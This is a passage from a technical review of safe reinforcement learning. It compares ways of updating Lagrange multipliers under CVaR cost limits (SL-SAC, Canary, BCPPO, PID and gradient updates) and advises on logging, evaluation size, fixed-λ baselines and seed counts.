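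δ/√ε.

With δ = 2, this is 2.8 at ε = 0.5 and 8.9 at ε = 0.05. The worst case occurs when the critic is wrong by 8.9 throughout the top 5 percent and exactly right everywhere else. This is a realistic concern because the critic has the least data in the tail.

Training with a limit of d − δ/√ε would in theory allow for the error, but δ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. The SL-SAC experiments used the original limit, with the critic's low training loss as evidence that δ was small. That loss compares the critic's predictions with targets built partly from its own predictions for later states, so it can be low even when both are wrong.

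The closest available comparison is with worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which does update λ from a critic's estimate of risk. The results do not consistently favour measured costs:

| Task | WCSAC average cost | WCSAC return | SL-SAC average cost | SL-SAC return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d velocity | 29.1 | 2,705 | 5.1 | 3,004 |
| Car Goal | 6.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 22.2 |
| Point Goal | 3.2 | 5.5 | 16.9 | 11.0 |

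WCSAC was less safe on the first task and more cautious on the other two. SL-SAC also trains its reward critics differently, and no ablation changed only the input to λ. The main argument for updating λ from measured costs is therefore that it avoids the critic's bias.

A designer could combine the two sources by using the critic to update an older measurement. Suppose the window's CVaR is 46, the critic's average prediction for the same iterations was 38, and its prediction for the current policy is 35. The critic has been 8 too low, so the corrected estimate is 35 + 8 = 43. This removes a steady bias in the critic and reduces the window's delay, but it is untested. It also requires the critic to predict the same quantity that the window measures. SL-SAC's critic would not meet this requirement, because it predicts discounted costs from individual states, while the window stores undiscounted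 episode totals.

### Collecting new episodes for the multiplier

If PPO updates the policy first and then updates λ from the same batch, the estimate describes the previous policy. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid this by collecting new episodes. Their method is a wrapper around PPO. PPO first updates the policy with λ and the CVaR threshold fixed. The updated policy then generates a new set of trajectories, and the wrapper uses these to update λ and the threshold while the policy stays fixed. (Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.)

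The extra episodes require many environment steps. Lee and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 trajectories per update and chose 8. If each one is a full episode of 1,000 steps, the update for λ uses 8,000 steps, about four times the 2,048 that PPO collects for the policy.

Splitting an existing batch to save data would be a mistake under a CVaR limit. In the exponential example, using only 10 of the 20 episodes for λ would lower the average estimate from 36.0 to 29.3. Updating λ before the policy, using all 20 episodes, also gives an up-to-date estimate and needs no extra episodes.

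Lee and colleagues instead constrain a CVaR that averages the worst 30 percent of time steps rather than the worst episodes. Eight episodes of 1,000 steps then provide 2,400 tail steps, although neighbouring steps are similar and carry less information than independent samples. But, leaving discounting aside, this per-step CVaR does not depend on whether the unsafe steps are spread across episodes or concentrated in one. Suppose 20 episodes of 1,000 steps contain 1,000 unsafe steps, either 50 in each episode or all in one. The per-step CVaR is the same in both cases because 5 percent of steps are unsafe, but the CVaR of the episode costs at ε = 0.05 is 50 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

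The step size for both λ and the threshold was 0.00005, chosen after testing values from 0.001 to 0.0000001. Neither available convergence proof covers equal step sizes. Chow and colleagues update the threshold fastest and λ slowest. Lee and colleagues' proof assumes a nearly optimal policy for each pair of λ and threshold values, and uses a much smaller step size for the threshold than for λ. Their proof allows a single trajectory per update because steps this small average out the noise over many updates.

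On four navigation tasks with the Point robot, the final policies had no unsafe steps in their last ten evaluation episodes:

| Task | PPO cost | PPO return | Wrapper cost | Wrapper return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

The limit on these tasks was zero. Costs cannot be negative, so the estimate was never below the limit and λ could never fall. A zero limit suits a strict ban on unsafe steps, but it does not test whether the update can hold a CVaR at a positive limit. It may also explain why the agent lost almost all its reward on the Button task.

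The velocity tasks are a better test because their limits were positive. In these tasks, λ and the threshold settled into small oscillations, and the threshold matched the cutoff for the worst 30 percent of speeds in 100 later episodes. Training took up to 18 million steps. The experiments reset the robot to the same initial state each time and added only a little noise to its actions, so episodes varied less than in the usual benchmarks. Lee and colleagues did not compare collecting separate episodes with reusing the PPO batch, so the benefit of the extra data is unknown.

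### Bounding the tail from the mean and variance

Canary, the method that Tangri and Calliess propose, replaces the tail estimate with a bound based on every episode in the batch. If an episode's cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that it reaches a higher value d:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε, and rearranging, gives

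μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ d.

The factor in front of σ is 4.36 at ε = 0.05 and 7 at ε = 0.02. The left-hand side equals the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have. A policy that satisfies the condition therefore keeps its CVaR at or below d, whatever the shape of its cost distribution.

The drawback is that the bound can make the policy more cautious than the limit requires. In the exponential example, μ and σ are both 10, so the bound is 53.6 when the true CVaR is 40. To bring the bound down to a limit of 40, the policy would have to cut all its costs by a quarter, which would lower the true CVaR to 29.9.

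Assuming a normal distribution would give a less cautious estimate, μ + 2.06σ at ε = 0.05, but in the exponential example this is 30.6, well below the true CVaR. Tangri and Calliess found that, for trained policies on two of their tasks, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation understated the probability of exceeding the limit by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

The bound is only slightly steadier than a CVaR estimate at moderate tail fractions. With 200 episodes from the exponential distribution, large-sample formulas put the standard deviation of the CVaR estimate at 11 percent of its value when ε = 0.05, compared with 9 percent for the bound. When ε = 0.01, the figures are 18 and 10 percent. Canary's advantage therefore grows as the tail shrinks, consistent with the earlier result on relative variance.

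The bound is no steadier than the CVaR estimate when most episodes have zero cost. In the rare-event example, a batch of 20 with no costly episodes has a mean and standard deviation of zero, so the bound is zero. A batch with one costly episode has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 21.8, so the bound is 100. The CVaR estimate takes the same two values. Tangri and Calliess state that their stability result requires the share of episodes with any cost to exceed ε.

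### How Canary enforces the bound

Canary does not store a multiplier. It builds on constrained policy optimization, which solves for the best allowed step within a trust region around the current policy. To estimate the variance with a critic, Canary writes the squared episode cost as a sum over time steps:

C² = sum of (c_t² + 2y_t c_t),

where c_t is the cost of a step and y_t is the cost accumulated before it. For three steps that each cost 1, the terms are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. The method adds y_t to the state so that the critic has the information it needs.

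If no step within the trust region satisfies the constraint, Canary ignores reward and reduces the tail bound. If the average cost alone is too high, Canary reduces that first.

An integral update could use the same bound, but it should use the version above, in which both sides are in units of cost. Canary's own constraint is the squared form, σ²(1 − ε)/ε − (d − μ)² ≤ 0. In the exponential example with a limit of 40, the squared form gives a violation of 1,000, compared with 13.6 in cost units, so a step size chosen for ordinary costs would be far too large.

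### Canary compared with CPPO and CVaR-CPO

Tangri and Calliess required that at most 2 percent of episodes exceed a cost limit. They tested three tasks with 30 seeds each: PointGoal, the IcyLake grid, and EcoAnt, where a four-legged robot has a limited battery. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method with a critic that predicts the cost distribution. The table shows averages over the second half of training. Jitter is the standard deviation of the violation rate during that period, after subtracting the variation expected from counting a finite number of episodes. A seed is safe if its average violation rate is at most 2 percent.

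| Task and method | Episodes over the limit | Jitter (percentage points) | Safe seeds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, Canary | 0.2% | 0.14 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt, CPPO | 4.8% | 2.09 | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt, CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 1.68 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal, Canary | 1.1% | 0.61 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal, CPPO | 4.5% | 2.22 | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal, CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 1.18 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake, Canary | 1.6% | 0.71 | 87% | 0.67 |
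| IcyLake, CPPO | 35.4% | 2.71 | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake, CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 0.75 | 53% | 0.93 |

CPPO's poor results do not seem to come from a lack of tuning. It was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess searched for, with at least 12 combinations per task. Their version has a fixed cost limit instead of the original moving one, and adds a PID gain. The selected settings were:

| Setting | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
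|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Step size for λ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| PID gain | 600 | 60 | 15 |

On EcoAnt, raising the gain to 600 reduced violations to about twice the allowed rate, but gains of 1,200 or more destabilized λ and made the reward collapse. The batches were also very small for a tail fraction of ε = 0.02. On average, only one episode in 50 falls in the tail, and each iteration collected only 2,000 time steps.

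The IcyLake failure had a different cause. All 12 settings ended with violation rates between 32 and 37 percent, and driving λ to its cap made no difference. Tangri and Calliess conclude that the CVaR penalty gave the policy no usable direction for reducing violations. A steadier signal for λ could not have fixed this, because λ was already at its cap.

Canary and CPPO also differ in how they update the policy, so CVaR-CPO is the fairer comparison. It uses the same trust-region procedure as Canary and differs mainly in how it builds the constraint. Canary's jitter was lower than CVaR-CPO's on all three tasks, but only slightly on IcyLake. Part of the larger gap on EcoAnt is probably due to the stricter constraint, since a violation rate near 0.2 percent has little room to fall and so tends to vary less.

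Canary's lower reward is clearest on IcyLake, where its return was 0.67 and CVaR-CPO's was 0.93. On PointGoal, Canary's return was 4.0 and CVaR-CPO's was 6.4, but their standard errors of 0.6 and 2.0 make the difference uncertain. CVaR-CPO also earned more on EcoAnt, but it broke the limit. Unconstrained PPO earned 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal, so all the constrained methods gave up most of the available reward on those two tasks.

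On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary seed ended with its own constraint still violated. Most of these policies were safe in practice only because the bound overstates the risk. With the same signal, an integral update would have kept raising the multiplier λ throughout, which is the runaway described earlier. To avoid this, a designer would need a looser limit or a smaller factor in front of σ, and either change gives up the guarantee.

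### Penalizing disagreement between critics

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) updates λ from an average cost and adds caution in the policy update. It trains five critics to predict future costs. Each critic starts from different weights and trains on a random 80 percent of the samples in each update. When the critics' predictions for an action differ, the policy update adds a penalty to that action's cost.

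Hou and colleagues compute the penalty with the Bachelier formula, an option-pricing result for the average amount by which a normally distributed value exceeds a reference level. They set this level a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' mean prediction, so the mean cancels and the penalty is a constant times the standard deviation of the predictions. With the default settings, that constant is about 0.002, so a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.02 to an action's cost advantage before normalization.

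The method updates λ with a PID rule based on the average cost per step, so it does not enforce a CVaR limit. Because λ multiplies both the ordinary cost and the disagreement penalty, both terms disappear if the average cost is low enough for λ to reach zero, even if the worst episodes are far too costly. On the Ant task, λ was positive in only 0.1 percent of the logged updates.

Disagreement also doesn't measure the spread of episode costs. Critics trained on plenty of data from a state where 5 percent of episodes fail can all predict similar average costs, so disagreement can be low despite the risk of failure. In a controlled test, disagreement was a better guide to a region when training data was removed from that region than when the same amount was removed elsewhere. This supports using disagreement to find gaps in the data, but not to estimate CVaR.

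Copying the controller's update rule as printed makes oscillation more likely, because the rule adds the three PID terms to the previous λ instead of setting λ equal to their sum. The proportional term then acts like an ordinary integral term, and the integral term accumulates twice. The rule does stop the running sum from growing while λ is at its cap. Without this safeguard, average CVaR rose on all three tasks in the ablation, including from 0.414 to 0.668 on Button, although results varied widely between seeds.

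The main comparison covers seven methods, five tasks and five seeds, for a total of 175 runs. BCPPO was compared with each of the other six methods on each task. In 13 of these 30 comparisons, it was at least as good on both average return and average CVaR, and better on at least one. In the other 17, one method had the higher return and the other the lower CVaR, so no method beat BCPPO on both measures on any task. The 95 percent confidence intervals favoured BCPPO on both measures in only three comparisons, two of which were against the researchers' own reproduction of WCSAC.

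These runs used an artificial cost that combined a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike. Each policy's CVaR was the highest cost among 20 evaluation episodes. On the Goal task, a version of CPPO had almost the same return as BCPPO and a lower CVaR (0.053 compared with 0.173 per step). On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian had about three times the return of BCPPO, and its CVaR of 0.54 was far below the limit of 3.4 on average cost. The results support BCPPO as one possible balance between reward and tail cost, but they give little reason to expect it to hold CVaR at a chosen limit.

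### Comparing the signals

The table compares the approaches on the exponential example at ε = 0.05, with batches of 20 episodes unless otherwise noted. Bias is relative to the true CVaR of 40.

| Signal for λ | Standard deviation | Bias | Delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of one batch | 12.6 | 4.0 too low | None | Many batches miss rare costs |
| CVaR of a batch of 200 | 4.4 | 0.5 too low | None | Ten times as much data per update |
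| CVaR of the last ten batches | 4.4, with similar errors in successive readings | 0.5 too low for a steady policy | 4.5 iterations on average | Little reduction in long-run jitter |
| CVaR of 20 newly collected episodes | 12.6 | 4.0 too low | None | Twice as much data for the same noise |
| Critic's estimate of the CVaR | Depends on the critic | Unknown, at most δ/√ε | Time for the critic to adapt | A steady error leaves a lasting violation |
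| Bound from mean and variance | About 15 | 13.6 too high | None | Lost reward, and no help with rare costs |
| Average cost, with a penalty on disagreement | 2.2 | Does not measure the CVaR | None | No control over the tail when λ is zero |

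## Checking a run and testing whether an update rule transfers

Plots of λ and the CVaR estimate are not enough to judge a training run, because both depend on the same few tail episodes. A reliable check needs episodes that did not affect λ. With that check, an experiment can show whether an update rule that works for average costs also works for CVaR.

The illustrations reuse the exponential example and the rare-event example (one costly episode in 50, with a limit of 30). Unless noted, ε = 0.05 and each batch has 20 episodes.

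### What to log

The most valuable record is the cost of every training episode, stored with its iteration number. A designer can later compute the CVaR at any tail fraction from these costs. Tetteh and Fleming could not do this for one group of runs because OmniSafe's logs do not include individual episode costs, so they plotted the average cost instead.

For each iteration, the log should also contain:

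- the raw CVaR estimate from the new batch, with the number of episodes N and the tail size εN
- the signal that the multiplier update receives after any smoothing
- the value of λ before and after the update, and how much the floor or cap changed it
- the threshold η, if the algorithm stores one, and the share of episodes above it
- the average cost

Every 50 iterations or so, the designer should pause training and run the current policy on separate evaluation episodes. The costs from these episodes should not be used in any update.

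Libraries sometimes smooth the signal without making this obvious. In OmniSafe, the logged episode cost is an average over the last 50 episodes, and the PPO-Lagrangian code updates λ from that average. With batches of 20 episodes, this average covers two and a half batches. In the exponential example, its standard deviation is 1.4 instead of 2.2, and the episodes are 0.8 iterations old on average.

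The logging window matters more if someone adds a CVaR estimate to the log. OmniSafe lets the user set a window for each logged quantity. If the code stores one CVaR estimate per batch and keeps the window of 50, the logged value is an average over 50 iterations. Its standard deviation is only 1.8, but its mean is 36.0 when the true CVaR is 40, and the estimates it averages are 24.5 iterations old on average. Pooling the last 50 episode costs and computing a single CVaR estimate from them gives a noisier result, with a standard deviation of 8.3, but its mean of 38.0 is closer to the true value and the delay is much shorter.

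The log can also be used to test the code. With a plain integral update, the change in λ must equal K_I times the sum of the logged violations, plus whatever the floor or cap added or removed. If the violations over 100 iterations add up to 50 and K_I is 0.01, λ should rise by 0.5. If it rises by 2, the code may be using Adam, reading a different signal or updating λ several times per batch.

### Matching patterns to causes

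| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost and λ swing regularly, with λ about a quarter of a cycle behind | The step size is too large for the policy's response | Cut K_I to a quarter of its value |
| λ follows individual batches while the evaluated CVaR barely changes | Batch noise enters through the proportional or derivative term | Set K_D to zero and halve K_P |
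| λ stays at zero for long spells, broken by jumps | Most batches contain no costly episode | Pool the costs of the last ten batches before sorting |
| λ stays at its cap while the evaluated CVaR exceeds the limit | The cap is too low, or the limit is out of reach | Double the cap once and see whether the CVaR falls |
| The signal averages the limit, but the evaluated CVaR is higher | The estimate is biased downward | Lower the training limit by the size of the gap |

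The quarter-cycle test should compare λ with the average cost rather than the CVaR signal. Under an integral update, λ is a running sum of that signal, so even a random run of high estimates makes λ peak after the signal does. The average cost is better evidence that the policy itself is oscillating. Evaluations every 50 iterations are too infrequent, because a full cycle takes only 69 iterations in the two-variable model with K_I = 0.01.

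A long spell with λ at zero is a problem only if the evaluated CVaR is above the limit. If the CVaR is below it, λ is zero because the policy meets the limit without a penalty.

The signal and the evaluation can also differ because of how the policy chooses actions. During training, PPO samples actions from the policy's distribution. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated policies using the mean action instead, which removes that randomness and can change how often the robot enters a hazard. The evaluation should sample actions as training does if it is meant to measure the signal's bias, and choose them as the deployed system will if it is meant to judge a policy before deployment.

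### The size of the evaluation

The large-sample variance formula gives the number of evaluation episodes. In the exponential example, the CVaR estimate from N episodes has a variance of 3,900/N. A standard error of 10 percent of the true CVaR is 4.0, so

N = 3,900 / 4.0² ≈ 244.

With 1,000 steps per episode, this evaluation takes 244,000 steps, or 2.4 percent of a 10-million-step training run. On average, the estimate is only about 0.4 too low.

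| Evaluation episodes | Standard error, exponential example | Standard error, rare-event example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 70% |
| 244 | 10% | 45% |
| 977 | 5% | 22% |
| 4,900 | 2% | 10% |

The rare-event example needs 20 times as many episodes because the estimate depends on a count of costly episodes, and 244 episodes contain only about five. An evaluation of 100 episodes has a 13 percent chance of containing none, in which case the bootstrap standard error would be zero. When an evaluation contains no costly episodes, it is better to calculate an upper bound on their frequency. After about 200 episodes without one, a designer can say with 95 percent confidence that they occur less than once in 67 episodes, the frequency that meets the limit of 30.

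Some of the failures described earlier are too small to detect even with a 10 percent standard error. In the exponential example, the sorted estimate leads to a true CVaR of 44.4 when the limit is 40. With 244 episodes, this excess is only one standard error. About 980 episodes are needed for it to be two standard errors.

Tetteh and Fleming used 100 episodes per policy and a tail fraction of 0.1, so each estimate was based on ten tail episodes, which they list as a limitation. In the exponential example, their protocol would have a standard error of 13 percent. That precision was enough to find the violations they reported. On the Push task with the Point robot, for instance, their own method had an average cost of 20, within the limit of 25, but a CVaR of 204.

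The share of episodes within the limit is a poor substitute for the CVaR. In one run on the Goal task, 94 of 100 evaluation episodes met the limit, but the CVaR was 116.2. The other six must have had an average cost of at least 177.

Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) by its evaluated CVaR creates a new bias. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true CVaR of 40 and each evaluation has a standard error of 4. The lowest of the ten results will average about 34. The designer therefore needs new episodes to evaluate the chosen checkpoint.

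### Gradient and PID updates on eight tasks

The first version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared update rules under average-cost limits on four navigation tasks. The version revised in March 2026 covers 2,480 PPO runs on eight tasks, including 2,000 from the fixed-λ sweeps described earlier. The other 480 runs compared a fixed λ chosen from those sweeps, a gradient update (their name for the integral update) and a PID update, at two cost limits with ten seeds each. No method was best on every task at both limits.

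The result is weak evidence about PID control in general, because the study included only one PID setting. That setting had K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term, while the gradient update's learning rate was 0.035, 350 times as large. Even allowing for the uncertainty about the optimizer, the PID gains were very small. With equal gains, the proportional term adds no more than one extra iteration of the integral term, so it provides almost no damping.

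This was slow for runs of 30 million steps, or 1,500 iterations. λ started at 1, and according to the sweep it had to reach 2.31 on the Goal task with a limit of 25. To raise the integral part that far, the violations had to add up to 13,100, an average of 8.7 per iteration over the entire run. On the Button task with a limit of 10, the required λ was 7.95, which would take an average violation of 46. The comparison is therefore mostly between a fast and a slow integral update.

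The first version gives more detail about the training curves:

| Task | Gradient, best return | Gradient, time over limit | PID, best return | PID, time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | Limit never reached | Limit never reached |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

The time over the limit counts only steps after a run first met the limit, and the best return comes from a step when the cost was within it. Spoor and colleagues observed clear oscillations in λ with the gradient update and smoother changes with PID, but a smoother λ did not always come with fewer violations. The failure on Goal may also have happened because λ rose too slowly. In this version λ started at 0.001, so a steady violation of 25 would have taken about 400 iterations to raise it to 1.

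The share of time a run spends over the limit is a poor measure of stability. If an update holds the average cost at the limit and the noise is symmetric, the measured cost is above the limit half the time. The 47.3 percent on Goal is close to what a well-controlled run would produce, while the 2.2 percent on Push suggests that the policy stayed below its limit. For a CVaR estimate, the share also depends on the cost distribution. When the average estimate is at the limit, the estimate exceeds the limit in 43 percent of batches in the exponential example and 30 percent in the rare-event example.

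In the first version, agents trained with the gradient update also learned to earn reward first and reduced the cost afterwards, whereas return improved more gradually with a fixed λ. On Button and Push, the gradient update finished with a higher return than the fixed λ. The starting value of λ probably explains part of the early difference, because PPO with λ = 0.001 is almost ordinary PPO. The revised version starts λ at 1, so its early training curves are not directly comparable with those in the first version.

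### A fixed-λ sweep as a baseline for CVaR

The same kind of sweep can show what a CVaR constraint can achieve without multiplier updates. The designer trains policies at several frozen values of λ and measures each policy's return and CVaR on separate episodes. The policy update must penalize the CVaR, as in the adaptive runs, and should use the same learning algorithm. In a preliminary sweep on the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues found that an off-policy algorithm produced a different trade-off between return and cost than PPO did.

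Suppose a sweep gives these results and the limit is 40:

| Fixed λ | Evaluated CVaR | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 20 |
| 1 | 51 | 19 |
| 2 | 43 | 17 |
| 3 | 37 | 14 |
| 4 | 33 | 11 |

The required λ, found by interpolation, is 2.5, with a return of about 15.5. An adaptive run that ends with an average λ of 1.6 and a CVaR of 46 lies on this curve. The policy responded normally, but the update settled on a λ that was too low, which suggests a biased signal or a clip. If the run instead averages a λ of 2.5 and still has a CVaR of 46, it lies above the curve. The average penalty is then correct, so swings in λ are a more likely cause.

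If no value of λ brings the CVaR down to the limit, changing the update rule is unlikely to help. Tetteh and Fleming tried seven fixed multipliers on HalfCheetah, and several kept the CVaR within the limit of 25 with returns near 2,900. In their Goal task results, as noted earlier, no policy met the CVaR limit.

A sweep also helps in choosing K_I, because its slope gives b/a in the two-variable model. In the revised study, lowering the average-cost limit from 25 to 10 raised the required λ from 0.80 to 1.07 on Circle and from 4.33 to 7.95 on Button. Raising λ by one unit therefore lowered the average cost by about 56 on Circle but only about 4 on Button. If a is 0.1 on both tasks, the largest K_I that avoids oscillation is about 0.00045 on Circle and 0.0060 on Button, a 13-fold difference. These slopes are for average cost, so a CVaR limit needs its own sweep.

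The fixed-λ baseline is less reliable when return rises almost in proportion to cost, as it did on the tasks in the first version. Suppose each extra unit of cost brings exactly 0.5 of reward. The most costly policy scores best when λ is below 0.5, and the safest scores best when λ is above it, so no fixed λ selects a policy in between. An adaptive λ can still keep the average cost near the limit by moving back and forth across 0.5. A fixed-λ policy is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper bound on what an adaptive rule can achieve.

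### Testing the update on a frozen policy

A test that takes little compute can find some errors before any training. The designer records a few thousand episodes from a frozen policy, computes their CVaR, and draws random batches of 20 from them. The designer then runs the multiplier update on these batches. If the CVaR of the full set of episodes is above the limit, λ should rise on average.

In the exponential example with a limit of 38 and K_I = 0.01, λ falls by an average of 0.02 per iteration until it reaches the floor, even though the true CVaR is 40. With a limit of 34, it rises by an average of 0.02. The drift changes direction at a limit of 36.0, which is 4 below the true CVaR, so the test shows the size of the bias without a training run. The same test on the rare-event example would expose a harmful clip on the violation, but it cannot detect oscillation, which occurs only when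 the policy responds to λ.

### An experiment on transfer

A full test has to separate three possible causes of failure: noise in the signal, bias in the signal, and the policy's response to a CVaR penalty. It can do this with four experimental arms.

| Arm | Signal for λ | Cost that the policy update penalizes | Noise as a share of the limit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Average of 20 episodes | Average | 0.22 | None |
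| Noisy average | The same, plus artificial noise | Average | 0.32 | None |
| Small-batch CVaR | CVaR of 20 episodes | CVaR | 0.32 | 10% too low |
| Accurate CVaR | CVaR of 200 extra episodes | CVaR | 0.11 | 1% too low |

The figures come from the exponential example, with limits of 10 on the average cost and 40 on the CVaR. Dividing all costs by the relevant limit gives K_I the same units in every arm. Each arm should run with at least the integral update and a proportional-integral update. Adam and clipped violations could be tested later.

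The extra episodes in the last arm should affect only λ. If PPO also learned from them, the policy would improve for a reason unrelated to the signal. Lee and colleagues also collected new episodes to update λ, but they used eight trajectories, which is too few for this purpose. The arms should be compared at equal numbers of iterations, because the accurate arm uses 11 times as many environment steps.

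The artificial noise should have the same skew as the errors in a CVaR estimate, where many low readings are followed by a large jump. Gaussian noise would not reproduce this pattern. The designer can get these errors by taking the CVaR estimates from the frozen-policy test, subtracting their average and dividing by the CVaR limit. Average cost is already somewhat noisy, so the added errors should be about 30 percent smaller than the recorded ones. As the policy improves, the designer should record new errors, because the noise in a real CVaR estimate changes with the policy.

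| Result | Main cause |
|---|---|
| The noisy average swings or collapses like the small-batch CVaR, while the accurate CVaR works | Noise |
| The noisy average works, but the small-batch CVaR settles above its limit on separate episodes, while the accurate CVaR works | Bias |
| The average-cost arms work, but the accurate CVaR also fails | The policy's response |

Repeating the small-batch arm with a training limit of 36 tests directly for bias. If the evaluated CVaR falls from about 44 to 40, the lower limit has corrected for the bias. If the accurate arm fails, the fixed-λ sweep narrows down the cause. If some fixed λ meets the limit, the policy may be responding too strongly for the chosen K_I. If none does, the CVaR gradient, which still comes from the original 20 episodes, may be too noisy to guide the policy.

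More than one cause may be present, so the sizes of the differences matter. Tangri and Calliess separate the violation rate, its jitter and the share of safe seeds, which shows whether a method is reliable because it is steady or because it stays far below the limit. The transfer experiment should report the same three quantities for the constrained cost, along with return and the share of iterations in which λ is at zero or at its cap.

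### Seeds and tuning budgets

For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm needs about

15.7 σ² / Δ² seeds,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds of the same configuration. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already had their initial training, reports that a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per arm and a gain of 2 points needs 99.

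Suppose the true CVaRs of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 8, and the experiment must detect the bias of 4.4 in the exponential example. With perfect evaluations, each arm would need 52 seeds. Evaluating each policy on 244 episodes adds a standard error of about 4, so each arm would need 65 seeds. With 977 episodes per policy, each arm would need 56.

Five seeds, a common number in the studies discussed here, are rarely enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues, who compared averages from five runs per task on an Atari benchmark and found that more than half of the comparisons showed an improvement where none existed. They recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. That is reasonable for return but could hide multiplier collapse in a few seeds. If eight of ten seeds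 have a CVaR of 40 and two have 120, the ordinary mean is 56 and the interquartile mean is 40.

Running more seeds does not correct for unequal tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared small tuning budgets with a full budget of 200 trials. On continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the number of trials even after the best scores had begun to level off. Every combination of rule and signal should therefore get the same number of trials, such as 25. These can cover 25 values of K_I for the integral update, but only a five-by-five grid over the two gains of a proportional-integral update. The final comparison should use new seeds, since the winning setting may have scored well partly by luck.

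The experiment should run once with the settings tuned for average cost and again after retuning every arm. If a rule fails in the first run but works in the second, the rule transfers but must be retuned.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends separate environments for training and evaluation and warns against relying on aggregate scores, because the effect of settings varies between environments. For multiplier updates, this means tuning on some tasks, testing on others and reporting each task separately. Because the response to λ varies so much between tasks, the designer should measure a²/(4b) on each task and set K_I to the same multiple of it.

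With two rules and four arms, and 25 tuning runs and 30 final seeds for each combination, the retuned part alone takes 440 runs per task. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues reported, this is about 10,000 core-hours before counting the extra episodes. Starting in a small environment is more practical. Tangri and Calliess used 500 seeds for one sweep on the IcyLake grid, with code compiled to run entirely on a GPU. The most informative arms could then be repeated on a navigation task.
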